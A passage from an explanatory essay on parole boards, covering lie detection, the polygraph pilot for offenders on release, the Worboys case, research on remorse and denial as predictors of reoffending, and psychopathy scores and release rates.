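Even a real gain might not carry over to hearings. The officers judged strangers telling short stories and received feedback on their answers. A board member seldom finds out whether an applicant was lying, and so has little chance to learn from mistakes or notice that a skill has faded. The low starting score suggests one modest use for training. People who score below chance may be relying on misleading signs, and a board could warn its members against those signs without expecting them to become reliable at detecting lies.

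### The polygraph after release

A polygraph records breathing, heart activity and sweating while someone answers questions. Examiners treat signs of arousal as possible evidence of lying, though honest people may be anxious too. In England and Wales, probation staff use polygraphs to supervise certain people on conditional release.

The government began a trial of compulsory polygraph tests for sexual offenders in the Midlands in April 2009. Gannon, Wood and colleagues (2012), in *The evaluation of the mandatory polygraph pilot*, compared 332 people who had to take the tests with 303 in other regions who did not. They counted disclosures, meaning new information from the offender that led staff to change the person's supervision, treatment or risk assessment. An offender might reveal, for example, that he now had more contact with children.

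The tested group averaged 2.60 disclosures, against 1.25 in the comparison group. About 77% of the tested group disclosed something, compared with 51% of the others. Tested offenders had spent longer under supervision, but the difference remained after the researchers allowed for that.

Most of these extra disclosures came before the test began, so the machine's readings can't have prompted them. Tested offenders made an average of 0.96 disclosures in the interview before the test, 0.21 during it and 0.31 afterwards. In ordinary supervision they disclosed about as much as the comparison group. People seem to have spoken up mainly because they expected the machine to catch them.

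The researchers did not assign people to the two groups at random. They also got their counts by telephoning the supervising officers, who knew which group each offender was in and may have felt they ought to report more disclosures from the tested group. The main measure was disclosure, so the evaluation can't show whether testing reduced recidivism.

A rise in disclosures also doesn't show that the test identifies liars. In the trial, 29% of first tests ended in a finding of deception and 13% were inconclusive. According to the online magazine The Justice Gap, the Ministry of Justice claims that polygraph tests are 81% to 91% accurate when used correctly. Suppose again that 20 of 100 people are lying, and that the test is equally accurate for liars and honest people. At 81% accuracy, about 16 liars and 15 honest people would fail. At 91%, about 18 liars and seven honest people would fail.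 The real results may be worse because, according to Porter and ten Brinke's review, the most common type of test often classifies honest people as deceptive.

The law limits some of this danger. Probation staff can't send someone back to prison merely for failing the test, but they can for missing it or for admitting a breach of the release conditions. They can also tighten supervision after a failed test, so a wrong result can still harm the person tested.

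Kotsoglou and Oswald (2021), in *Not 'very English'*, object that probation services are using a long-discredited test, the polygraph, to extract damaging statements from people after release. Supporters can reply that a statement may be true and useful even if the polygraph is unreliable. But if the method works because people overestimate the polygraph, the authorities have an interest in keeping them misinformed, and the benefit may shrink as more people learn about the test's weaknesses.

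The government has nevertheless expanded the programme. According to the University of Kent's *The benefits of polygraph testing for sexual offenders*, the evaluation led to compulsory testing across England and Wales from January 2014. A 2021 law extended testing to people convicted of terrorist offences, as the Ministry of Justice's *The use and operation of counter-terrorism polygraph examinations* explains. In July 2021 the ministry also began a three-year trial with high-risk domestic abusers, according to its *Mandatory polygraph tests factsheet*.

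### Checking what the applicant says

Outside the laboratory, people seldom catch a lie by watching the liar. Bond and DePaulo cite a 2002 study in which people described how they had discovered a lie. They rarely mentioned the liar's behaviour at the time. They usually found out days, weeks or months later, through physical evidence or information from someone else.

Parole boards can check an account better than most people can, because they have a file. A member can compare the offender's account of the crime with the judge's remarks, the police evidence and the victims' statements. Porter and ten Brinke describe a 2007 study that made this kind of comparison for people who had committed homicide. The offenders tended to play down their planning and leave out major details, yet their accounts were still believable. Someone who heard only the account could not have noticed what was missing.

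The file may be wrong, as Justice Marshall's examples in *Greenholtz* showed, so a conflict between the file and the applicant's account doesn't prove that the applicant lied. But it is a reason to investigate and, unlike an impression of shiftiness, it gives members something specific to ask about.

The order of the questions can also matter. Suppose the police found sleeping tablets in a man's car. If the interviewer begins by mentioning the tablets, a guilty man can invent an innocent reason for having them. The interviewer could instead start by asking what he kept in the car, who else drove it and whether he used any medicines. A guilty man who doesn't know what the police found must either admit a damaging fact or risk contradicting the evidence. An innocent man will usually just answer. The interviewer reveals the tablets only after the man has given his account, then asks him to explain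 any contradiction. Psychologists call this the strategic use of evidence.

In a 2006 experiment that Porter and ten Brinke describe, police officers trained in this technique correctly judged 85.4% of suspects in a mock crime, compared with 56.1% for untrained officers. If a board were right about 85% of both liars and honest people, it would disbelieve 29 of the 100 applicants in the earlier example, including 17 who were lying. It would believe the other 71, of whom only three would be lying. These results would be much better than those from judging by manner.

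The technique would probably help a parole board less. The suspects in the experiment had taken part in a staged event, and the officers held evidence about it that the suspects had not seen. Parole applicants know much of the evidence from their trials, and in England they also receive the file that the panel reads. Hiding the file to catch liars would be unfair, and applicants could not correct its errors.

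A board could still use part of the method without hiding anything permanently. A member could take the applicant's full account at an early interview, before the board asks the police for further records, then disclose those records and let the applicant respond. Members can also compare what an applicant has told different interviewers over the years. Neither approach would help much in judging a promise about the future, because no record can contradict it.

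### The Worboys case

John Worboys was a London taxi driver who told women passengers that he had won money and offered them drugged champagne to celebrate. In 2009 a jury convicted him of 19 offences against 12 women, including one rape, committed between October 2006 and February 2008. He received an indeterminate sentence with a minimum term of eight years, less the time he had already spent in custody. He insisted for about six years that he was innocent, then admitted the offences he had been convicted of in May 2015, nine months before he could first be released. He then completed a treatment programme for sexual offenders.

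A panel of the Parole Board heard Worboys's case in November 2017 and directed his release the following month. According to *DSD and NBV* (Leveson, Jay and Garnham, 2018), the High Court's judgment on that decision, three psychologists thought he posed a low risk of sexual offending. The prison and probation staff who gave evidence opposed his release, and the file contained repeated warnings about impression management. Worboys gave evidence for about 50 minutes. The panel concluded that he took full responsibility, understood why he had offended and had learned to be open with professionals. It also noted that his explanation was consistent with what he had said in treatment and to his assessors.

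That consistency was weak evidence, because a man can tell the same false story to several people. The psychologists' opinions also depended partly on his story. One of them rated his risk as low partly because he seemed open and had given what looked like full accounts of his offences. The panel appeared to have several independent reasons to release him, but many of them depended on his telling the truth.

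Worboys's story was also less consistent than the panel believed. He blamed his offending on a break-up with a partner in 2005. He told one psychologist that he first offended in December 2005, and another that he started after an incident with the same woman in the autumn of 2006. He said that he had used the sleeping tablet Nytol on only one victim. He denied penetrating a woman with a vibrator, although the jury had convicted him of assault by penetration. In the chair's notes of the hearing, the judges found no question from the panel that tested his credibility.

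The panel could easily have obtained better evidence. The file included references to more than 80 potential victims and to a civil case some of them had brought against the Metropolitan Police. The panel did not ask for the judgment in that case or for the prosecutor's opening speech from the criminal trial. It did not even have the trial judge's sentencing remarks, which the rules required.

The judge in the civil case had found in 2014, without challenge from the police, that Worboys had committed more than 105 rapes and sexual assaults. The judgment described a kit in his car that included small bottles of champagne, condoms and strips of Nytol. One of the women who sued, known as DSD, had reported an attack in May 2003, and police scientists had found traces of Nytol's active ingredient in her urine. If Worboys attacked her, a break-up in 2005 can't have started his offending.

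DSD and another woman, NBV, asked the High Court to overturn the decision. Nobody had challenged a direction to release a prisoner before. To win, they had to show that the decision was irrational, which in English law means that no sensible panel could have made it.

Leveson and the other judges first considered only the evidence before the panel. They found the decision "surprising and concerning" and said they would have asked Worboys more questions. They suspected that he might have been "steering adroitly between admitting too much and too little". But three psychologists had supported the panel's view of his risk, and the judges held, with some hesitation, that the panel had not been irrational in leaving his account untested.

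But the judges held that the panel should have looked for more evidence, because Worboys had kept up a false denial for six years and seemed skilled at managing impressions, the file pointed to dozens of other possible victims, and the case depended on whether he was now being honest. They cancelled the release direction and sent the case to a new panel.

The Parole Board's lawyer had argued that the Board could not consider whether Worboys had committed other crimes. A board is not a criminal court, and a prisoner might have no fair way to answer dozens of untried allegations. The judges agreed that a board must not decide whether someone is guilty of a crime that no court has tried, but said it may use evidence of other offences to test the applicant's account. This distinction is sensible but hard to keep to. A member who has read 80 accusations may struggle to treat them only as a source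 of questions, and a prisoner could stay in custody because of crimes that nobody has proved.

A deeper objection is that even an honest account of the past may be a poor guide to future behaviour. One of the three psychologists told the court that accepting full responsibility was not associated with lower rates of reoffending. Worboys's lawyer argued that the panel already knew he was a serial offender, so evidence of more victims would have added little. These arguments are weaker because the panel had relied on his insight into what led him to offend and on his ability to manage those risks himself. If he had lied about when and why he began, he and his supervisors might have been watching for the wrong warning signs.

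The High Court (2018) stressed in its official summary that it had not found Worboys too dangerous to release. Whether he was too dangerous was for the new panel to decide. In November 2018 the legal blog obiterj (2018) noted in *John Radford* (the name Worboys now uses) that he was to stay in prison. In 2019 he pleaded guilty to drugging four more women, and those offences had begun years before the break-up that he said had triggered his offending.

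In the same case, the High Court held that Rule 25 of the Parole Board Rules 2016, a blanket ban on making information about parole proceedings public, was unlawful. DSD and NBV had learned of the release from the media in January 2018 and could not read the panel's reasons until a court ordered their disclosure. The government changed the rules in May 2018 so that victims and the public could get summaries of decisions. New rules in 2019 let the prisoner or the justice secretary ask the board to reconsider certain decisions they thought irrational or procedurally unfair, without first going to court.

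## Does remorse show that a person is safe to release?

Worboys's panel gave him credit for taking full responsibility for his crimes. Many boards look for this and for remorse, which is painful regret for having harmed others rather than for being punished. Parole boards may also look for insight, an understanding of why the applicant offended. Remorse can help a board pick out safe applicants only if people who feel it reoffend less, if board members can recognise it, and if displays of remorse are still useful evidence when applicants know that showing it may get them out.

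### Guilt, shame and reoffending

Psychologists have mostly studied guilt and shame rather than remorse. In this research, guilt means feeling bad about something one has done, and shame means feeling bad about oneself. Remorse is closer to guilt because it concerns the harm done.

*Two Faces of Shame* (Tangney, Stuewig and Martinez, 2014) measured how prone 476 jail inmates were to guilt, to shame and to blaming others. The researchers interviewed 332 of them a year after release and obtained arrest records for 446. People more prone to guilt were less likely to reoffend in that year. Proneness to shame made no overall difference, apparently because it had two opposing effects. Shame-prone people tended to blame others, and people who blamed others reoffended more. But among people equally inclined to blame others, the more shame-prone reoffended less. The researchers suggest that shame-prone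 people may withdraw from company after release, including bad company (quoted in *Can Shame Predict Whether a Released Felon Will Reoffend?*, Pacific Standard).

A larger German study from 2008, by Hosser and colleagues, followed 1,243 young prisoners for a median of about two years. Those who more often felt guilt reoffended less, and those who more often felt shame reoffended more. *Remorse, Psychopathology, Psychopathic Characteristics, and Recidivism among Adolescent Offenders* (Spice, 2013) points out that the German researchers measured each feeling with a single question, which asked about the past week and didn't mention the crime.

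Spice used fuller questionnaires with 97 teenagers on probation in British Columbia and followed them for up to six months. Guilt was again associated with less reoffending, while shame and blaming others were both associated with more. Adding guilt also improved predictions that already included the "remorse" ratings from standard assessments of young offenders. One of those assessments allows raters to infer a lack of remorse from bragging about crimes or from repeatedly harming people, and another combines remorse with empathy. The sample was small, but the result suggests that assessors who rate remorse may be missing guilt, the part of it that helps predict reoffending.

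All these people described their feelings to researchers, who had no say in their release. The evidence is weaker for remorse that people express to officials. *Remorse in Parole Hearings* (Bronnimann, 2020) cites a 1988 study of people on probation and a 2000 study of violent offenders in Canada, and neither found a significant link between remorse and recidivism. In two later studies of young offenders who met their victims to agree on how to repair the harm, those who expressed remorse at the meetings were less likely to reoffend.

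Suppose that 60 of 100 applicants feel real remorse, and that 12 of those 60 and 12 of the other 40 would reoffend if released. The correlation between remorse and not reoffending would be about 0.11. A board that could detect remorse perfectly, and refused all 40 applicants without it, would prevent 12 people from reoffending but hold 28 who would not have reoffended. It would also release 12 remorseful people who went on to reoffend.

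Frederic Reamer, a former member of Rhode Island's parole board, told Bronnimann that he often saw prisoners express what he took to be sincere remorse, go free, and return within a year for a similar crime. Most of them struggled with addiction. Just after watching an applicant swear to stay clean, the director of Arizona's board remarked, "They always say that and they mean it too." People who sincerely want to change may still fail when they face unemployment, a break-up and old friends who still use drugs.

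### People who deny their crimes

Denial is easier to study than remorse because it is easier to observe. Most of the research concerns sexual offenders. Ware, Blagden and Harper report in *Are categorical deniers different?* that about 30% to 35% of imprisoned sexual offenders deny outright that they committed an offence. If a lack of remorse is dangerous, these people should reoffend more than those who admit their crimes.

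On average, people who deny their sexual offences are no more likely to commit another than people who admit them. Hanson and Morton-Bourgon combined nine studies covering 1,780 people in a 2004 meta-analysis and found that denial had an effect on sexual recidivism of d = 0.02. The statistic d measures the gap between two groups in standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect. Public Safety Canada's *Is Denial Always A Problem For Sexual Offenders?* (2008) similarly reports that about 10% to 15% of each group commit another sexual offence within five years.

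An average near zero can conceal opposite effects in different groups. Nunes, Hanson and colleagues (2007), in *Denial Predicts Recidivism for Some Sexual Offenders*, divided men by their scores on a short risk scale. They reported these rates of sexual recidivism:

| | Denied the offence | Admitted it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-risk men | 15.5% | 9.1% |
| Higher-risk men | 15.7% | 26.6% |

Among men who admitted their offences, the higher-risk group reoffended about three times as often as the lower-risk group, but among deniers the two groups reoffended at almost the same rate. The researchers had not expected denial to be linked to less reoffending in any group.

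Later studies disagree about how denial relates to sexual reoffending, so a board can't do much with it. Langton, Barbaree and colleagues, in *Denial and minimization among sexual offenders*, followed 436 men for more than five years on average. Whether a man denied or played down his offences after treatment did not predict sexual recidivism. Among 102 men who had no further treatment, however, playing down the offence did help to predict recidivism when considered together with the risk score. Harkins and colleagues found in 2015 that men who denied responsibility were less likely to reoffend sexually, whatever their risk level. But Ware and colleagues note that this finding disappeared when the researchers looked at particular types of offender separately.

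Interviews with men who had stopped denying their crimes suggest one explanation for these results. The men said they had denied the offence mainly to avoid stigma and shame and to keep their families. Wanting to keep his family also gives a man a good reason not to reoffend. Ware and colleagues compared 40 deniers with 37 admitters in an Australian prison and found that the deniers were more prone both to shame and to blaming others, but scored no higher on a standard risk scale. In the American jail study, those two traits had opposite associations with reoffending, so they may partly cancel out here too.

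These findings don't prove that denial is harmless. If boards hold deniers longer, deniers will be older when they leave, and older people reoffend less. In the Australian study, the deniers' average age was 53 and the admitters' was 46. A few deniers may also be innocent, which would lower the group's reoffending rate. But boards that treat denial as a serious warning sign rely on an assumption that researchers have repeatedly tested and failed to confirm, at least for sexual offences.

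### Can officials recognise remorse?

Twenty-three criminal judges in Connecticut disagreed about almost every sign of remorse when Zhong, Baranoski and colleagues (2014) interviewed them for *So You're Sorry?* Some thought a defendant who hung his head was showing respect, while others saw a lack of remorse. Eye contact impressed some judges and offended others. Silence could mean shyness, fear or mental illness, or that the defendant didn't care. One judge ordered young offenders to write letters of apology because they might comfort the victim. Another never did, and some judges said victims found such letters intimidating.

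The judges' confidence varied just as much. One said, "I am pretty good at picking out the fakers", and another thought it "the height of arrogance" for a judge to claim to know. A lowered head can't be good evidence both for remorse and against it, but the interviews don't show how often two judges would disagree about the same person. Zhong and colleagues found their judges partly through referrals from other judges and didn't show them all the same defendants.

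Real and fake remorse may look slightly different on video. For *Crocodile Tears* (2012), which Bronnimann describes, ten Brinke and colleagues asked people to talk about something they truly regretted and to fake remorse about something they did not. They coded the emotion on each person's face in every thirtieth of a second of video. People who were faking moved between more emotions and spent less time with a neutral expression. No board member can code faces this closely during a hearing. The people in the study also had no parole at stake, and an honest applicant who is frightened of the board may well show shifting emotions too.

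California's parole commissioners say they judge remorse less by applicants' facial expressions than by what applicants seem to believe. *How parole boards judge remorse* (Young and Chimowitz, 2022) analysed interviews with 25 of them, about a third of the state's total. These commissioners saw a remorseful person as someone who accepted the official account of the crime, blamed it on a flaw in himself, credited prison programmes with changing him, and shared the prison system's ideas of right and wrong.

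Some of what the commissioners looked for could plausibly bear on risk. They refused one applicant who had an excellent prison record, a degree and several job offers. When they asked about the brutal way he had suffocated someone, he said only that he had made a bad judgement. A person who can't say what he did may not know what to avoid. Another commissioner was troubled that some applicants didn't know the name of the person they had shot.

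Other signs had more to do with deference. One man had covered his gang tattoos with a large cross to show that he had left the gang, but the commissioner counted this against him because prison rules forbid tattoos. Another applicant described talking a fellow prisoner out of stabbing someone. Because he hadn't reported it to staff, a commissioner concluded that he was still a criminal. The commissioners argue that someone who breaks rules under constant watch will break them outside. The Pennsylvania study supports this for breaches of parole conditions but not for new convictions. It is also strange to hold preventing a stabbing against a man when the main concern is his violence.

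Commissioners also tended to treat any mention of outside causes as an excuse. People inclined to blame others did reoffend more in both the American jail study and Spice's. But Young and Chimowitz cite Shadd Maruna's 2001 comparison of former prisoners, in which those who stayed out of crime were more likely to explain their past offences by outside circumstances, while persistent offenders felt doomed to keep offending. The two findings may be compatible, because a person can explain a crime by circumstances, as in "I grew up around gangs and joined one at 14", without blaming the victim or saying that it couldn't be helped. A commissioner who treats every such explanation as an excuse will fail to distinguish it from blaming others.

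### How insight became central in California

The California Supreme Court made judgements about remorse more important while trying to make parole decisions fairer. State regulations already listed "signs of remorse" among nine factors in favour of release. In *In re Lawrence* (2008), the court reviewed Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger's decision to deny parole to Sandra Davis Lawrence, who was serving a life sentence. It held that neither the board nor the governor could refuse parole merely because the crime was terrible. They had to connect the crime to the danger the person posed now. But it said a lack of insight or remorse could establish that connection.

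In 2008 the same court decided the first of two cases called *In re Shaputis*. It acknowledged that prisoners express insight and remorse in different ways, with "no special formula" for doing so. Before that ruling, the governor had cited lack of insight in 12% of his decisions to reverse a grant of parole, and the following year he cited it in 78%, according to Young and Chimowitz. Critics objected that the regulations didn't mention insight. In the second *Shaputis* case, in 2011, the court answered that existing factors, such as remorse and the prisoner's attitude to the crime, covered it.

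*Lawrence* stopped officials from refusing release because of the crime alone, but still let them refuse it because the applicant seemed to lack insight into the crime, and he could never prove that he had it. The courts ask only whether "some evidence" supports a refusal. If a commissioner finds an applicant's explanation shallow, a judge reading the transcript will seldom be able to say that there was no evidence for that finding.

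Two scholars whom Young and Chimowitz cite have criticised how this works in practice. Shammas watched 20 hearings of life-sentence prisoners and concluded that preparing for one takes verbal and academic skills that many prisoners lack. Paratore argued that remorse and insight had become inseparable, and described remorse as an emotional state that the system expects prisoners to learn from its programmes. Both criticisms suggest that the board may be partly judging prisoners' education. A commissioner could reply that someone who can't explain his crime after 20 years to think about it may be more likely to reoffend. That is possible, but the studies of guilt measured people's feelings rather than their ability to explain themselves.

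### When applicants know what the board wants to hear

Even if remorse predicts good behaviour, asking for it may destroy its value as evidence. The argument has four steps:

1. Saying that one is sorry costs an applicant almost nothing.
2. Applicants know that boards reward it.
3. Insincere applicants therefore have as much reason to say it as sincere ones.
4. If both groups say it equally often, hearing it tells the board nothing about which group an applicant belongs to.

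Economists call statements of this kind cheap talk. But many applicants still fail to express remorse, and the average remorse score in the Kentucky and Nevada hearings was only about 5 out of 10. If insincere people fail more often, perhaps because they can't imagine what a victim feels, then silence or a clumsy excuse is informative even though an apology is not.

Suppose that 60 of 100 applicants are sincere, and that 54 of them express remorse convincingly, as do 30 of the 40 insincere applicants. These figures are invented.

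| | Sincere | Insincere | Total | Share who are sincere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expresses remorse | 54 | 30 | 84 | 64% |
| Does not | 6 | 10 | 16 | 38% |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 | 60% |

Hearing remorse raises the chance that an applicant is sincere from 60% to only 64%, while not hearing it lowers the chance to 38%. It would make sense for a board with these applicants to require remorse but not treat it as a reason for release, and board members say they do roughly this. Reamer called remorse essential but no guarantee of release. David Tidmarsh, a psychiatrist who sat on the Parole Board for England and Wales, thought expressions of guilt "important and probably necessary", according to Bronnimann. California's questions about the 12 steps of Alcoholics Anonymous worked the same way.

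The reply has two weaknesses. First, six of the 16 people in this example who fail to express remorse are sincere. In real hearings, they might include people with little education, people whose medication flattens their emotions and people whose lawyers have told them not to discuss the crime. Second, the table is about sincerity, but the board needs to know about reoffending. Denial is the clearest way of failing to express remorse, and among sexual offenders it doesn't predict reoffending on average. A board therefore seems to learn little more from the absence of remorse than from its presence, at least with these offenders.

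Commissioners know that applicants rehearse. They told Young and Chimowitz that they distrusted "buzzwords" and asked unexpected questions to get past prepared answers. One caught an applicant reading from a sheet of yellow paper and decided that another prisoner had coached him, although the man said he simply didn't speak well. Yet commissioners also wanted applicants to prepare, reasoning that someone who prepares for a hearing will probably prepare for a job interview. One said that applicants should go over their statements repeatedly without sounding rehearsed. Good performers are best able to do that, and some of them will be insincere.

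Boards could give more weight to actions that an insincere person would find too much trouble. California's regulations include trying to repair the damage and helping the victim among their examples of remorse. Years of steady work with a victims' charity are harder to fake than a speech, especially if they began long before the first hearing. But prisoners may also act only to impress the board, and some prisons offer few programmes. Commissioners tended to treat complaints about the lack of programmes as excuses. Still, actions may do more good than words even when the motive is selfish. A man who takes a course on addiction only to impress the board may learn something from it, just as prisoners in Georgia behaved better when good conduct could bring an earlier release.

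### The innocent prisoner's dilemma

A prisoner who did not commit the crime can't honestly express remorse for it. He can tell the truth and probably stay in prison, or confess falsely and improve his chances of release. Daniel Medwed called this the innocent prisoner's dilemma in a 2008 article of that name, which Bronnimann cites. A false confession may also make it harder for the prisoner to clear his name later.

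Boards have good reasons not to accept a claim of innocence. A court has already found the prisoner guilty, and a board has neither the evidence nor the powers to hold another trial. Most prisoners who deny their crimes are presumably guilty. If denial didn't hurt their chances of release, some would never face what they had done, and victims would have to watch them go free without admitting their crimes. Supporters of requiring an admission also argue that a person can't plan how to avoid another offence if he won't discuss the first.

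Denial is also evidence of innocence, though weak evidence. Suppose that three of 100 prisoners are innocent and that all three deny the crime, along with 30 guilty ones. Innocent people then make up 9% of those who deny and none of those who confess. A board that refuses every denier will keep all three innocent prisoners in prison. If the pressure to admit guilt makes one of them confess, the board may credit him with insight into a crime he didn't commit. That pressure also makes guilty people's confessions, such as Worboys's late one, less informative.

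California's regulations forbid the board to require an admission of guilt, and applicants may refuse to discuss the crime. But most of the commissioners who spoke to Young and Chimowitz said that refusing would hurt an applicant's chances, because they would have no way to judge remorse. The rule therefore does little to protect an innocent applicant. One commissioner said her main advice to applicants was to answer every question, including those about the crime.

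A board can avoid most of the dilemma by taking the conviction as correct and judging the risk from the applicant's record, age, conduct and plans, giving denial no weight of its own. This would not free all innocent applicants, because the board would still assess them as guilty. Prisoners who deny their crimes can also be treated. The Australian prison that Ware and colleagues studied ran a programme for deniers that did not try to change their story. The main drawback is for victims who want an admission, and a board has to decide whether that is a reason to keep someone in prison.

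### Drop remorse or assess it better?

Bronnimann offers boards two options: they can stop considering remorse or try to assess it more consistently.

Boards that want to stop considering remorse need to do more than delete the word from their rules. New York's list of parole factors doesn't mention remorse, yet the state's courts often discuss whether the board considered it properly. Bronnimann proposes that members read out an instruction at the end of each hearing, explaining that nobody can assess remorse accurately or fairly. She bases this on research showing that juries are better at disregarding evidence when told why they should. Courts could also overturn refusals that rested only on a lack of remorse. She thinks ending interviews would probably be one of the most effective steps, but it would also take away applicants' chance to correct errors in their files and take part in the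 decision.

Remorse would still affect decisions through psychologists' reports. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), a widely used rating of psychopathic traits, includes an item for lack of remorse. Trained assessors seem to have some of the same trouble judging remorse that judges have. In a trial with Swedish prisoners that Bronnimann cites, raters agreed moderately well on the whole checklist but less well on the remorse item (0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement).

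Remorse can also matter for reasons unrelated to prediction. Some people think that a remorseful offender deserves less punishment. Others value an apology because it may help the victim, or because it shows that the offender accepts the community's rules again. A board's legal test determines whether it may act on these reasons. Nebraska's test arguably allowed it to, but the English test of public protection does not allow a board to keep a safe person in prison because he isn't sorry.

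Bronnimann proposes that boards that continue to consider remorse agree on a detailed definition and train members to use it. The training would warn them that researchers have found no firm link between expressed remorse and reoffending, that officials are often too confident in their ability to recognise remorse, and that race, class and gender can affect how they perceive it. Members would have more time for each case and would write down their reasons before announcing a decision.

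A shared definition of remorse would probably make decisions more consistent, and would at least stop two members from reading the same lowered head in opposite ways. But members can agree and still be wrong, and the more exactly a board describes the remorse it wants, the easier it is for applicants to fake. A definition based on conduct over many years would be harder to exploit than one based on what people say at the hearing. Michael Proeve and Steven Tudor, whose account of remorse Bronnimann recommends, say that the best evidence is consistent behaviour over time and in different situations. Most of that evidence would already be in the file before the hearing.

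## Are manipulative people released more often?

Psychopathic people seem more likely than most to benefit from an interview, since psychopathy is partly defined by charm, lying and a lack of remorse. In the best-known study, psychopathic prisoners in Canada were about two and a half times as likely as others to be granted conditional release. But the researchers worked from files and did not observe any hearings. A later study in Massachusetts found that charming, callous men had no such advantage. Both studies measured psychopathy with the PCL-R rating scale, so their conclusions depend on what that scale measures.

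### What the PCL-R measures

The Canadian psychologist Robert Hare developed the PCL-R. An assessor reads the person's records, usually interviews the person too, and scores each of 20 items as 0, 1 or 2 according to how well it fits. Totals run from 0 to 40. Hare and Neumann (2009), in *Psychopathy*, sort the items into two broad factors, each with two parts:

| Factor | Part | Items | Maximum points |
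|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interpersonal | Superficial charm, grandiosity, pathological lying, manipulation | 8 |
| 1 | Emotional | Lack of remorse, shallow emotions, lack of empathy, failure to accept responsibility | 8 |
| 2 | Lifestyle | Need for stimulation, living off others, lack of realistic goals, impulsivity, irresponsibility | 10 |
| 2 | Antisocial | Poor self-control, early behaviour problems, juvenile delinquency, revocation of conditional release, many types of crime | 10 |
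| Neither | | Promiscuity, many short marital relationships | 4 |

Researchers usually call a person psychopathic if they score 30 or more, although some European studies use a cutoff of 25. About 15% of the male offenders in Hare's samples reached 30. Hare and Neumann accept that psychopathy is a matter of degree, so a man who scores 30 differs little from one who scores 29.

A high total doesn't mean that someone is manipulative. A man could score zero on all four interpersonal items and still reach 32. Another could get all 16 points for Factor 1 and still fall well below 30 if he held down a job and had a short criminal record. Such cases are probably uncommon, because people who score high on one factor tend to score high on the other, and Hare and Neumann regard a psychopathic person as someone who scores high on both. But *Psychopathic Personality*, a review of research and policy,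 argues that high scorers are a mixed group and that a single policy for all of them is likely to fail. A study that compares people above and below 30 therefore can't show whether charm, or something else about the high scorers, explains a difference in release.

### How far can a board trust the score?

The PCL-R's manual puts agreement between two assessors rating the same person at 0.87 out of a possible 1. In 2020 thirteen experts led by David DeMatteo objected to the use of the PCL-R in American death penalty trials, where prosecutors cite it to show that a defendant would be violent in prison. They argued that agreement is often much worse in legal cases. According to Palo Alto University's *What not to use in assessing risk for institutional violence*, the experts thought it might be around 0.60 in contested cases. At that level, someone with an average score could plausibly belong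 anywhere from the 11th to the 89th percentile.

Assessors hired by the prosecution also tend to give higher scores than those hired by the defence, even when they rate the same person from the same information. DeMatteo's group called this adversarial allegiance.

Hare, Olver and colleagues (2020), in *The PCL-R and Capital Sentencing*, replied that the critics had taken their evidence from hearings about detaining sexual offenders, not from death penalty cases. In Canadian studies the average agreement was 0.78, and it rose to 0.87 when they left out one unusual study. They blamed poor scores on assessors who lacked training or ignored the rules. Neither side was entirely detached, since Hare receives royalties from the PCL-R and two of the critics had helped write the omitted study.

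A release board sees only the score, so it matters little to the board whether the checklist or the assessor is at fault. The board can still ask who hired the assessor, what records the assessor read and whether anyone else scored the applicant independently. The stakes are high enough to justify these questions. In California, a state psychologist had to assess prisoners serving life sentences before their hearings. LAist reports that Robert Dixon took the PCL-R in 2009, after 26 years in prison.

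Even with a reliable score, a board wouldn't know which psychopathic applicants to refuse. Hare and Neumann call psychopathy a well-established risk factor for recidivism and violence, but part of that link is expected because several items in the score count past offending. Queen Mary University of London's *Predicting violence among psychopaths is no more than chance* reports a 2013 study in which standard risk tools could not identify which psychopathic prisoners would commit violence. The study's lead researcher said that 40% of them were later convicted of it. If a board refused everyone in a group like that, about three in five of the people it held would not have been convicted of violence after release.

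### The Canadian files

Porter, Ten Brinke and Wilson (2009), in *Crime Profiles and Conditional Release Performance of Psychopathic and Non-Psychopathic Sexual Offenders*, reviewed the files of 310 men in Canada's federal prisons. The 90 who scored in the psychopathic range had longer criminal records than the others, yet were about 2.5 times as likely to be granted conditional release when they applied. Spears (2010), in *Early release too easy for psychopaths*, reports that psychopathic men who had committed sexual offences were 2.43 times as likely to be granted release, and those who had not were 2.79 times as likely.

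Canadian prisoners can apply for day parole, which usually means spending nights in a hostel, or for full parole. If they get neither, they are normally released by law, under supervision, after two-thirds of a fixed sentence. Riskier prisoners typically have to wait for this statutory release. Porter and colleagues' abstract refers to successful applications, so they were probably counting parole and similar decisions, since statutory release requires no application. The abstract doesn't separate the types of release or mention any adjustment for age, sentence length or the number of times each man had applied.

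The number of applications could matter a great deal. If every application has a 30% chance of success, a man who applies three times has a 66% chance of succeeding at least once. He would look more than twice as persuasive as a man who applied once, even though boards were no more likely to grant each of his applications. Grandiose people may well apply more often because they expect to win. This explanation fails if Porter and colleagues compared success per application.

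The size of the effect is also less clear than the headlines implied, because the figure of 2.5 may be an odds ratio. Researchers often report such results as a ratio of odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 30% of the other men succeeded, psychopathic men would have a success rate of 75% if 2.5 is a ratio of chances, but about 52% if it is an odds ratio, which is still much higher than 30%.

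Another difficulty is that the checklist score partly depends on past release. One of the 20 items is revocation of conditional release, and assessors can give points for it only to someone whom the authorities have already released at least once. A man with 28 points might reach 30 because an earlier board released him and he broke his conditions. His release would then have contributed to his being classed as psychopathic, rather than psychopathy helping him win release. The item is worth at most two points, so it probably explains only a small part of the result.

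Porter and colleagues predicted that psychopathic men would win release by performing convincingly at their hearings, and concluded that these men were highly skilled at persuading parole boards. But their files recorded who was released, not how anyone behaved at a hearing. Hare and Neumann are more careful with the evidence on sexual offenders, writing that psychopathic ones get out early "presumably because they are adept at impression management".

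Persuasion is still a reasonable guess, because boards would normally be expected to refuse men with worse records, but it may have happened outside the hearing. The parole board also relies on reports from therapists and case managers, and Porter told Spears that psychopathic prisoners were "probably putting on a good show for everyone". If so, a board that stopped interviewing applicants would still read favourable reports of their treatment. The psychologists' opinions of Worboys, for example, depended partly on his own account.

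The psychopathic men returned to prison about one year after release, compared with two years for the others, according to *Get out of jail early in Canada* (Maclean's). *Investigation of the criminal and conditional release profiles of Canadian federal offenders* (Porter, Birt and Boer, 2001), an earlier study of 317 prisoners, also found that prisoners with high psychopathy scores failed sooner after release. Low scorers did better on release as they grew older, while high scorers did worse, which matters to a board that expects all prisoners to calm down with age.

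The boards' own choices may have widened the gap in 2009. If they released a large share of the psychopathic applicants but only the safest of the others, the two released groups would differ more than the two groups of applicants did. Some men may also have gone back to prison for breaking the conditions of their release rather than for new crimes. Even so, the men who won release most easily appear to have been among the worst risks, and the boards evidently did not allow enough for that.

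### Massachusetts and Finland

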